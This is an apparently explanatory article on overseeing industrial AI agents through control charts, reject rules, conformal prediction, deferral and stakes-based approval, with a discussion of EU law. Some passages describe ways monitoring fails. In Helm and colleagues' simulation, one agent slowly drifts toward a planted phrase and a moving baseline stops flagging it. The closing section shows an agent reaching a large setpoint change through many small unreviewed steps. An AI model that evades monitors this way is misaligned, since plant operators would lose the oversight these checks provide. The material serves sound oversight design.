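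The rule would probably need changes before a plant could use it. For a single, normally distributed indicator, two-sigma limits give a false alarm about once every 22 readings, or roughly once a day with hourly checks. The published formula also combines newtons, percentages and seconds in one distance without scaling them, so a rise in overshoot from 16% to 18% would count for more than a rise in tension error from 0.4 to 2 newtons. Dividing each measure by its standard deviation would correct this.

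### Readings that depend on earlier ones

The run lengths above assume that each reading is independent of the last. In a plant this is often false, since a tank that is warm at noon will still be warm a minute later. ISO's *Control charts* (2020), which ISO confirmed in 2026, notes that most quality data in continuous industries such as chemicals are autocorrelated, meaning that readings are related to earlier ones. Frequent sampling makes autocorrelation more likely. Chin and Apley (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, explain that positive autocorrelation typically makes limits too narrow and false alarms too frequent. Alwan and Roberts (1995), in *The Problem of Misplaced Control Limits*, examined 235 quality-control applications to see how often they violated the charts' assumptions.

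One remedy is to adjust the limits to match the plant's actual variation. Suppose humidity moves the agent's underlying reversal rate around its 4% average with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and humid spells last several days. The standard deviation of the daily count then rises from 2.77 to 3.41 and the Shewhart limit from 16.3 to 18.2, so it takes 19 reversals in a day to trigger a review. A CUSUM needs a larger correction because consecutive humid days all add to its running total.

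The other remedy is to fit a model that predicts each reading from earlier ones and to chart the residuals, the differences between prediction and reading. If the model is right, the residuals are uncorrelated and the ordinary limits apply. But its predictions quickly adjust to a fault. Suppose each reading carries over 90% of the previous one's departure from the mean. When the process shifts to a new level, the first residual contains the whole shift, but the next prediction includes 90% of it, so later residuals contain only a tenth.

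This can make detection very slow. Chin and Apley simulated charts tuned to give one false alarm in about 500 readings. With independent data, the best EWMA detected a step of 1.5 units in 5.5 readings on average. With 90% carry-over, an EWMA of the residuals took about 130 readings to detect the same size of step. ISO adds that users have to keep checking that the model is still valid, because otherwise they can't tell a modelling error from a process change.

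For an agent's owner, adjusted limits on daily totals are probably the better starting point. Daily totals are usually less correlated than readings taken every minute, and *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* finds that the EWMA remains quite good at detecting shifts when data are correlated. The owner can also set the limits by simulation, drawing repeatedly from the baseline and widening the limits until false alarms are as rare as intended. Each draw should be a run of consecutive days, because shuffling single days would remove the correlation between them.

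### Planned changes that look like faults

A new product grade, warmer cooling water in summer or a new version of the agent's model can all shift the record. The chart would correctly signal a change, but the owner would learn nothing new. If this happens every month, the owner may start to dismiss alarms without checking them.

The remedy is to record each planned change and its expected effect on the chart before the change happens. If engineers expect a new grade to raise reversals from eight to ten a day for two weeks, an average of ten needs no review, but an average of fifteen does. Once the process settles, the owner approves a new baseline. Recurring conditions, such as summer and winter operation, can each have their own baseline.

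For agents built on language models, the list of changes has to include changes outside the plant. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift may begin in the model, the tools or the document retrieval system. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which applies CUSUM alarms to agents' operating data, treats recalibration for each deployment as mandatory. A baseline from one site therefore shouldn't be copied to another without checking that it fits.

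When an agent returns to service after a review, the owner can detect a failed repair sooner by starting the CUSUM's total at h/2, which makes the chart temporarily more sensitive. In the standard case in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this head start cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the mean time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

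Every new baseline also starts with little data. Thirty days at 200 adjustments a day would establish a 4% reversal rate only to within about half a percentage point. If the true rate were 4.5%, 17 reversals would occur by chance about every 106 days instead of every 330. The chapter suggests widening the limits until the intended false-alarm rate is likely despite this uncertainty. In its example with 100 baseline readings, raising L from 2.938 to 3.384 gives 90% confidence of at least 465 readings between false alarms. Detection slows only slightly.

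### A baseline that contains the fault

Control charts detect change, so they can't detect a fault that was there from the start. If a sensor read 5 °C low throughout the baseline period, the agent's mistaken responses to its readings are part of the normal record. If operators rarely checked the agent's decisions during that period, a low reversal rate is also part of that record.

Before relying on the baseline, the owner should therefore check the main sensors against independent instruments, remove days with known faults, and have someone review a random sample of the agent's decisions, including those that operators left in place. This work is slow, but it only has to be done once for each baseline.

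A chart can also use a target in place of the agent's history. Suppose the plant considers a 2% reversal rate acceptable. The mean is then four reversals a day, the Shewhart limit is 9.9, and ten reversals trigger a review. An agent that has always run at 4% would have about a 90% chance of setting off an alarm in its first week. The same agent would have counted as normal indefinitely on the historical chart. But somebody has to justify the 2%, possibly from the cost of errors and reviews, because the agent's own record can't justify it.

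A moving baseline, which keeps only recent data, can miss a fault that develops gradually. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes a simulation of five language-model agents that learned by asking one another questions. With a fixed baseline, the chart repeatedly raised alarms as the agents legitimately learned. A baseline of the latest 200 time steps avoided most of these alarms. The researchers then made one agent increasingly answer with a planted phrase instead of using what it knew. When this change took 10 steps, the chart clearly detected it. When it took 800 steps, the limits shifted with the change and the readings stayed mostly within them, while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell.

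Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. Their slow fault was deliberate, but a fouled heat exchanger or a drifting sensor could produce a similar gradual change. An owner can reduce the risk by keeping both baselines, using the moving one to detect sudden changes and the original for comparison at each routine agent review. Any lasting difference between them needs an explanation before the owner approves a new normal.

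Even a sound baseline helps little in judging a single decision. An adjustment that would ruin a batch raises the day's count of reversals by at most one, and only after an operator has caught it. Stopping it requires a way to identify it among the other 199 before it takes effect.

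## The view that the agent should ask for review when it is unsure

Only the agent handles every adjustment before it reaches the plant, so on this view the agent should pick out the decisions that need a person. It should act when it is sure and ask when it isn't. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) calls this an assistance gate, where the agent can't continue until it receives clarification or confirmation.

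Uncertainty can also flag a new situation before anyone knows the outcome. If a pump starts to vibrate in a way unlike anything in the agent's training data, the agent's uncertainty should rise immediately, but the plant may need weeks to find out whether the agent ordered the right repair. Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, advises manufacturers to escalate unfamiliar decisions as well as risky ones. Google's cooling software used a simple version of this in 2018, discarding low-confidence actions.

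### Chow's reject rule

The standard rule for when to ask for review comes from research on machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow published it in 1970, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. The rule applies to a classifier, a program that assigns each case to one of several classes and gives each class a probability. For a maintenance agent, the classes might be the possible causes of a pump fault.

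Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a refusal to answer cost c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Refusing is cheaper when c is lower than that, so the rule, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it, is:

> refuse if the highest class probability ≤ 1 − c

Suppose c is 0.2 and the agent gives bearing wear a probability of 0.70, misalignment 0.20 and cavitation (vapour bubbles in the pump) 0.10. Acting on bearing wear has an expected cost of 0.30, so the agent should ask. If the probability of bearing wear is instead 0.88 or 0.96, the agent should act, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require knowing which of the two is correct. The estimate only has to be on the correct side of 0.80.

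Chow's analysis assumes that the true probabilities are known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites evidence that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies similar reasoning to language-model agents, which often misjudge their own accuracy.

A threshold can also be based on rankings alone. *LEASH* (2026), a method for agents that operate computers, sets each threshold so that a chosen share of reference tasks exceeds it. With a target of 5% and 200 reference decisions, the threshold would stop the ten most uncertain. This helps control the reviewers' workload, but it does not estimate how many of the other 190 decisions are wrong.

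### Coverage and error

In selective prediction, one function makes a prediction and another accepts or refuses it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits this division to El-Yaniv and Wiener. Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles itself, so an agent's coverage is 100% minus its escalation rate. The selective error rate is the share of those cases that it gets wrong.

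Raising the threshold usually lowers both. The table shows an invented day on which eight of the 200 adjustments are wrong.

| Agent asks when its confidence is below | Sent to a person | Errors among these | Coverage | Errors among adjustments the agent handles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 100% | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| 0.80 | 20 | 5 | 90% | 3 of 180 (1.7%) |
| 0.95 | 80 | 7 | 60% | 1 of 120 (0.8%) |

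The first 20 reviews include five errors and the next 60 only two. If confidence had no connection with error, 20 reviews would include fewer than one error on average, and the selective error rate would stay near 4% at any threshold. Panigrahi recommends checking what share of the cases flagged as uncertain needed correction, which here is 25% at the lower threshold and 9% at the higher one. The owner would also need to sample adjustments that the agent didn't flag, to find the errors it missed.

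*RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) builds this kind of rule into a system for inspecting steel. The system sorts images into six types of surface defect and recommends accepting, reworking or rejecting the steel according to the type. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.90, or its first choice leads its second by less than 0.10, a person decides instead. The system handled 33 of the 270 test images itself (12.22% coverage) and classified all 33 correctly.

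The classifier was right on 268 of the 270 images, and the rule sent people 235 of those correct classifications to catch the two errors. The system decided only 33 cases automatically, so the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of those decisions extends down to 89.43%. The second test has no effect, because a classifier with at least 0.90 confidence in one class can have at most 0.10 in any other, which makes its lead at least 0.80.

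A classifier that is right 99% of the time but seldom reaches 0.90 confidence is underconfident, and a lower threshold might have caught the same two errors with far fewer reviews. Some caution is still reasonable, since mild artificial degradation of the images cut accuracy to 87.78%. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya used public benchmark images and recommend resetting the thresholds on representative data before using the system in production.

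### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to asking a person for help and does not account for whether the person will be right. Methods for learning to defer also model the person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) presents a method in which a program learns from samples of an expert's decisions both how to classify cases and which ones to hand over.

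Comparing the agent's accuracy with the reviewer's can reverse the decision that a confidence threshold would make. Suppose the agent is 70% likely to be right about a vibration fault, and the night shift gets such faults right 60% of the time. Handing the case over would make a wrong diagnosis more likely. If the agent is 90% likely to be right about a stuck valve, but an operator standing beside it would be right 97% of the time, the agent should ask, provided the improvement is worth the operator's time. The comparison can be difficult for the agent to make because the operator's advantage may come from information the agent can't see.

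Much of the earlier research also assumes that a person's accuracy is constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models accuracy that rises with practice and then falls with fatigue, so sending one case to a person affects how well they handle the next. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for experts' work queues. Its method learns a language model's accuracy during deployment from human feedback that arrives late and covers only some of the cases.

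Handing over a case completely can waste information the agent has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the model and the person each rely on a different piece of information. The system gets half of the cases right no matter how it divides them between the two, while a predictor that combines both pieces of information does better. An agent with a pump's vibration record might therefore ask the operator whether the pump sounds different, then use both the record and the answer to decide.

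Language models can be poor at combining evidence, though. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested seven models on 150 simulated runs of a chemical plant. Each model diagnosed the fault first on its own and then with a specialist program's diagnosis.

| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.67% |
| Language models given the specialist's diagnosis | 77.43% |
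| Specialist program alone | 83.33% |
| Perfect choice between the first and third | 92.76% |

The specialist could have corrected a model's mistake in 295 cases, but the final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. The models had not been trained to judge when to trust the specialist, which learning to defer would teach them. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (Wu, 2025) gives a language model priority over a statistical diagnosis when the two conflict, and reports accuracy more than 28 percentage points above baseline models on simulated data. Kim's results suggest that a plant should also compare such a combination with its best single component before adopting it.

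### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, chosen so that the set contains the right answer at a rate fixed in advance. Suppose a plant wants that rate to be 80% for its pump diagnoses. It has nine past faults whose causes mechanics confirmed, and the developers kept all nine out of the agent's training data.

1. For each past fault, calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the true cause. A high score means that the agent considered the true cause unlikely.
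2. Put the scores in order. Here they are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85.
3. Find the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of past cases and α is the acceptable failure rate. With n = 9 and α = 0.2, this is the eighth score, 0.60.
4. For a new fault, include every cause whose score would be 0.60 or less, which means every cause with a probability of at least 0.40.

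| Pump | Bearing wear | Misalignment | Cavitation | Causes in the set | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Bearing wear | Act |
| B | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | Bearing wear, misalignment | Ask |
| C | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | None | Ask |

The guarantee assumes that the new fault is of the same kind as the other nine, so its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the true cause. The agent's probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to hold, but inaccurate ones tend to produce larger sets and so more requests for review.

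A higher rate requires more past cases. For 95%, the formula gives position 9.5, which rounds up to ten, but there is no tenth score. The set would therefore include every possible cause, and the agent would always ask. The plant would need at least 19 confirmed faults before a 95% set could exclude any cause. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) notes that a 100% set always contains every possible answer and is useless.

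Someone also has to decide what the agent does with each prediction set. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) describes a 2023 robot planner that asked for help whenever its set held more than one option. *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares three rules for a crop sprayer. Under the strictest rule, the machine sprays only if "weed" is the only label in the set. Under the loosest, it sprays whenever the set includes "weed", which suits a farmer who would rather waste herbicide than miss a weed.

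For numerical predictions, the set is a range. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) found that single-value predictions identified 1.9% of the batches that went out of control, while conformal ranges identified over 80%. Ranges wide enough to catch that many will usually flag some sound batches too, so an owner would need to know the false-alarm rate before adopting them.

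The guarantee holds on average across all cases, but not necessarily for a particular pump or type of fault. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own conformal method. If one fault in ten is cavitation, the sets could leave out cavitation every time it occurs and still contain the true cause in 80% of cases overall.

Even with an 80% guarantee, the agent can be right less than 80% of the time when it acts. Suppose that 50 of 100 sets contain several causes and include the true one 48 times, while the other 50 contain a single cause and are right 32 times. Overall, 80 of the 100 sets include the true cause, which meets the guarantee. But the agent acts only on the single-cause sets, where it is right 64% of the time. The owner should therefore measure accuracy separately for the cases that the agent handles alone.

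The count of positions also fails if new cases differ from old ones. The cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) likens this to a stable, in-control process. A new pump model or a drifting sensor could violate this requirement, so the guarantee may not hold in the unfamiliar situations that self-escalation is supposed to catch. A control chart of the scores for newly confirmed faults would help show when the old cases no longer apply.

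### Ways to estimate uncertainty

All these rules need a measure of uncertainty, and what the plant can measure depends partly on its access to the model. A company that rents a language model often sees only the text the model produces.

| Method | What it measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | How far separately trained models differ on the same case | Outputs only, but from several models |
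| Repeated answers | How often one model gives the same answer to the same question | Outputs only |
| Semantic entropy | How widely repeated answers vary in meaning | Outputs; the original version also uses the model's word probabilities |
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate, in words or as a number | Outputs only |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model considered each word or part of a word | Probabilities that some suppliers provide |
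| Hidden states | Patterns of activity inside the model | The model's internals |

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with answers that use different words for the same thing. "Replace the bearing" and "fit a new bearing" count as one answer. If p is the share of answers with each meaning, the simplest version is:

> entropy = −Σ p ln p

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of zero. If seven recommend a new bearing, two recommend realigning the shaft and one recommends cleaning the inlet, the entropy is 0.80. Ten different recommendations give 2.30.

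Disagreement between different types of model can be a good signal for requesting review. The machining system in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) misjudged the wear on a cutting tool three times in its evaluation and flagged all three cases for review. Two flags came from disagreement between a neural network and a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and the third came from a low confidence of 0.62. Three errors are too few to establish how often the system would fail to flag an error. Agreement is also weak evidence when the models share an input, because they would all receive the same bad data from a faulty temperature sensor.

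How uncertain an agent appears can depend on the method used to measure its uncertainty. Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, compared two methods on printing defects in Philips shavers, with the aim of sending uncertain units to people. When the task was to tell fingerprints from smudges, an ensemble of five networks showed some uncertainty about what it had learned, while a Bayesian network, whose internal weights vary from one run to the next, showed none. Both classified all 16 test images correctly, and the researchers suspect that the zero reflects the method and the small test rather than real certainty. An owner who switches methods therefore has to set a new threshold.

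Whether review helps also depends on the source of the uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and a reviewer can often help when the agent faces an unfamiliar situation. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that more data wouldn't remove, such as passing clouds over a solar farm, which a reviewer probably can't predict any better than the agent.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) uses this distinction in a learned controller for a local electricity network. The controller sets generator output, charges batteries and adjusts voltage equipment. Several versions of a model each estimate the range of results an action might produce. The spread within each estimate represents ordinary variation in sunshine, demand and prices, and the disagreement between the estimates represents epistemic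 uncertainty. If the disagreement passes a threshold, a slower, more conservative optimisation program takes control.

Zhang tested the design only in simulation. In a real network, the owner could count these handovers as forced returns to conventional control.

### Ten steps at 98%

A maintenance agent might diagnose a fault, check the stock, order a part and book a crew, all as parts of one task. If a task has ten steps and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is:

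> 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

If a task has ten steps and an agent has an independent 2% chance of error at each, nearly one task in five would contain an error. Yet an agent that accurately judged its confidence at 98% for each step would never ask for review if it asked only when confidence fell below 95%. For the whole task to be 98% reliable, each step would have to be about 99.8% reliable.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two ways to combine the confidence scores for individual steps, which are multiplying them and taking the lowest. Taking the lowest score reveals a single weak step but misses small doubts that add up over many steps. If ten steps each score 98%, the lowest score is 98%, but the product is about 82%.

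A workable rule would be for the agent to ask for review before any step that would bring the product of its confidence scores since the last human check below 90%. At 98% a step, the product is 90.4% after five steps and would be 88.6% after six, so the agent would ask before the sixth. The calculation would restart once a reviewer had confirmed the work so far.

Real steps are seldom independent. If each step is right 98% of the time overall but errors cluster in the same few tasks, as many as 98% of tasks could be free of errors. Dependence can also make later steps worse. An agent that identifies the wrong pump in its second step may order the correct bearing for that pump in its sixth, with high confidence. *UProp* (2025) separates the uncertainty that arises in a step from that inherited from earlier decisions, and finds that the inherited part matters. Methods that score each step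 alone miss this inherited uncertainty. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) describes the same problem when one agent passes a mistake to another.

Agents can also check during a task whether they are likely to succeed. *LEASH* tests uncertainty once at the start and again at each action. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), the agent keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed and hands over the task when success looks unlikely. Both methods hand the task to a stronger model, and Shaikh's evidence comes from simulation. A plant could use a stronger model as a first reviewer, but it should leave those handovers out of the escalation rate.

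### When asking is the wrong response

An unsure agent may be able to resolve its doubt without human review by taking another sensor reading or waiting for a laboratory result. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that the choice between acting, looking and asking depends on the time and resources another observation would take, whether it would resolve the doubt, and the consequences of a mistake. A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for these factors. In tests with exploration robots, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) found that a policy learned from past data and the current situation led to more progress per alert and less work for operators than a threshold rule.

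Reversibility matters most when the agent can't learn any more before acting. An agent that is 85% sure of a new level setpoint for a storage tank can try it and change it back an hour later. If it is equally sure about adding a catalyst that nobody can remove from the reactor, a person should probably review the decision first.

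## The view that the stakes of an action should decide

On this view, an action should go to a person if an error could do serious harm or if, as with the catalyst, nobody could undo the result. If a single error could injure someone or destroy equipment, a person should approve the action every time, even if the agent has never made that error and reports high confidence.

Part of the argument comes from Chow's reject rule, under which an agent should act without asking only if its confidence is above 1 − c. Here c is the cost of asking divided by the cost of a wrong decision. Suppose asking takes €20 of an operator's time. If a wrong tank level costs €100 to correct, c is 0.2 and the agent should act when it is more than 80% sure. If a wrong dose of catalyst ruins a €200,000 batch, c is 0.0001 and the agent would have to be more than 99.99% sure.

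A plant could hardly establish that an agent is that reliable. Showing with 95% confidence that it makes fewer than one error in 10,000 catalyst doses would take about 30,000 doses without an error, or about 27 years at three doses a day. The agent adjusts tanks far more often, but a good record with tanks is only weak evidence that it doses catalyst reliably.

Approval reduces the risk without removing it. If the agent gets one dose in 1,000 wrong and the reviewer catches nine errors in ten, one dose in 10,000 will still be wrong. If that is too many, the plant also needs a physical safeguard, such as a feeder that can't hold more than a safe dose.

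### Scoring an action

A plant that accepts this argument has to sort its agent's actions by their stakes. Dayos, a company that sells software for automating office work, did this before its agent went live. It scored every type of task on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse the action, and whether a person could realistically review it at each step. Its method appears in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

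Severity depends on both the command and the state of the plant. A change of 2 °C may be trivial in steady operation but dangerous while a reactor is starting up. Manditereza therefore suggests that a process optimisation agent should do no more than monitor during start-ups, shutdowns and changes of product grade, when operators control the plant directly.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on its consequences. One command can return a reactor from 125 °C to 110 °C, but the batch may already be ruined. IMDA gives the example of a change that triggers a contract or a sale. An order for a bearing might be free to cancel for an hour but impossible to cancel once the supplier ships it, so a review the next morning would come too late.

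Difficulty of review can be a reason to give an agent more autonomy or less, depending on the stakes. When minor actions are too frequent for anyone to review each one, the agent can take them alone and someone can check a sample. Human approval offers no protection if a dangerous action is too fast for anyone to review, so the plant should leave that action to an interlock or conventional control.

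IMDA gives no formula for combining Dayos's three scores. Averaging them would be a poor choice because an action that is easy to review could score well even if an error would be catastrophic and permanent. If an action could cause severe, irreversible harm, it is safer to decide on that basis alone and to use the other scores only for other actions.

Some schemes also score the likelihood of an error. This makes sense for ordinary actions, since a fault that costs €500 every day matters more than one that costs €5,000 every ten years. For the worst outcomes, it makes the decision depend on the agent's record again, and that record is too short to give much evidence of how likely those outcomes are.

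### Four levels of autonomy

Manditereza proposes four levels of autonomy for industrial agents. The last column places three actions of the example plant's agent on them.

| Level | What the agent may do | Action at the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring and alerting | Observe the process and notify people | Adding catalyst to the reactor |
| 2. Recommendations with human approval | Propose an action, which a qualified person approves or rejects | Changing the reactor's temperature setpoint |
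| 3. Constrained autonomous execution | Act alone within strict limits and in defined conditions | Changing the storage tank's level setpoint |
| 4. Broad autonomous authority | Coordinate several systems and make significant changes without approval at the time | None |

The tank belongs at level 3 because an error does little harm, an operator can correct it within an hour, and reviewing every change would take more time than it saved. The reactor's temperature belongs at level 2 because an error could ruin a batch, but changes are infrequent enough for an operator to consider each one.

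Catalyst dosing is the hardest action to assign to a level. Level 2 would be defensible, since an operator can easily review three proposals a day. Level 1 is more cautious, because the agent reports only that the batch is ready and the operator works out the dose independently. An operator who sees the agent's figure first may accept it without checking it.

The levels have to apply to individual actions, because one agent may take all three. If the plant set a single level to suit the catalyst, operators would have to make all 200 of the agent's daily adjustments themselves. If it set the level to suit the tank, the agent would add catalyst on its own.

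Manditereza offers no evidence that four is the right number of levels. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, has three. Under this guidance, agents take low-risk, reversible actions alone, notify an operator when they take medium-risk actions, and wait for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. The middle tier could be useful in a plant when an operator who sees the notice still has time to reverse the change.

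The two schemes also leave open how much a good record should count. Manditereza would start almost every new agent at level 1 and reserve level 4 for agents that have performed reliably in diverse conditions. A strict defender of the stakes view could let a good record count this way for the tank, where a few errors are tolerable, but not for the catalyst.

### Who decides that an action needs approval

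In May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Under this guidance, high-impact actions must wait until a person approves them. The examples of serious errors include resetting a system and deleting critical records.

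The agencies also want requests to delete logs, which the owner's counts depend on, held until a person has approved them.

Under the guidance, companies should also make agents stop and escalate in uncertain situations. An agent can therefore add reviews to those people have prescribed, but it can't cancel any, so the example agent still has to wait for review even if it is 99.9% sure of a catalyst dose.

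The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would rule out any agent that sets a reactor's temperature, but the guidance focuses on language-model agents in IT systems. For operational technology, it refers readers to CISA's December 2025 principles, which give the weaker advice to limit active control.

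IMDA published version 1.5 of Singapore's framework in the same month. It recommends human approval at several kinds of checkpoint:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data or doing something that may create legal liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments.
- **Atypical actions**, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

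Users may add their own checkpoints, for example on purchases above a certain amount. The checkpoint for atypical actions compares an action with the agent's normal record. It could stop a maintenance agent that normally orders two bearings from ordering 40, even if the total cost were below the approval limit.

IMDA prefers that the system itself enforce such checkpoints, because an agent may not follow a written instruction. An agent without access to the catalyst feeder can't operate it, however the agent interprets its prompt. The framework also recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule agents and how long each review takes, and matching the response to an alert's priority.

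An approval rule also has to specify what happens when nobody answers. IMDA suggests refusing the action by default. AWS suggests a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default.

In a plant, refusing an agent's request isn't always safe. If a reactor is overheating and the agent asks to lower the temperature setpoint, a refusal leaves the reactor heating. The owner should therefore define a safe default for each action that needs approval. For the reactor, the default might be a lower temperature that the conventional controls can hold until somebody responds.

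### Dayos and its IT tickets

Dayos used its three scores to divide the work of an agent that handles every internal request for IT support.

| Share of tickets | Stakes | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests | The agent proposes a solution, the user confirms it, and no engineer takes part |
| 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Updates to accounting codes, failed connections between programs | The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
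| 10% | High severity, hard to reverse | Software releases, security changes | The agent may not act |

The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for each action in the automated 60%, and a designated reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Dayos says it will reconsider some of the closed actions as safeguards improve and are shown to work in real use.

These percentages come from IT tickets, so they are no guide for plant control. The share that a company can automate depends on its mix of work, and a plant where most decisions affect a reactor might automate far less than 60%. The audit interval may not transfer either. If Dayos audits every two weeks, the example plant's agent would make 2,800 adjustments between audits. Two weeks might be acceptable for a tank level but would be much too long for anything that damages equipment within days.

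Even in IT, an action described as "fully reversible" can have effects that can't be undone. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but the person who had it may already have read a confidential file. IMDA reports that the agent saved Dayos $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate for any of the three groups. The case is therefore a useful example of how to sort actions, but it provides no evidence on whether Dayos sorted them correctly.

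### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will turn part of this approach into law. It imposes duties on deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, for systems it classes as high-risk, but none of these duties applies yet.

Article 26 contains the main obligations for deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, according to the text in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The requirement for authority would rule out making the person who oversees a high-risk agent phone for permission to stop it.

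According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must monitor the system as its instructions for use direct. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and, without undue delay, inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider (the company that developed or marketed the system), then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The law firm Taylor Wessing adds that deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. Article 26 sets no numerical risk threshold for suspension, so deployers have to choose their own.

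*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties and changed which systems they cover.

| Industrial AI system | Do Article 26 duties apply? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in critical infrastructure (Annex III of the Act) | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a product such as pressure equipment, if the product needs a third-party safety assessment (Annex I, Section A) | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
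| Safety component of machinery (Annex I, Section B) | No; machinery law applies instead | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| Agent that only improves performance and whose failure couldn't endanger health or safety | No | None |

A safety component is a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Under the new regulation, an AI system used only for purposes such as optimisation or automation doesn't count as one unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This is close to the stakes view, since the severity of a failure can matter more than the software's stated purpose. An agent that saves steam on a stable column would probably not be a safety component, but one that sets the temperature of a reactor prone to runaway reactions might be.

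But an agent that is a safety component is high-risk only if it also belongs to one of the Act's listed categories. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts six critical-infrastructure uses in Annex III: digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical manufacturing isn't among them. A chemical company that installs an agent as separate software may therefore have no Article 26 duties, even if the agent controls a dangerous reactor.

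The European Commission also published draft guidelines on the categories in May 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes AI used for optimisation. A utility shouldn't rely on that exclusion for an agent whose failure could hurt someone, because the regulation expressly covers such failures.

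The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where Article 26 doesn't apply, although National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists machinery among the products whose AI duties start in August 2028. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, will cover AI safety functions such as a vision system that detects people near a machine. The Commission must add requirements to it that reflect the AI Act's rules for system design and for providers, so they will probably bind manufacturers more than the factories that use the machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cautions that the practical effect of these requirements will depend on what the Commission writes.

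High-risk systems that are on the market or in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Union applies this date to the first unit of each model, so a utility could install a new unit of an exempt model in 2030 without taking on these duties. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports critics' concern that companies will rush risky systems to market before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which may affect some municipal utilities.

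### When small actions add up

All these schemes assess actions one at a time, so an agent can make a large change without review by making a series of small ones. Suppose the example plant lets its agent move the reactor's setpoint by up to 0.5 °C without approval. Twenty increases of that size would take the reactor from 110 °C to 120 °C, the top of its normal range, even though the plant meant to reserve a change that large for a person.

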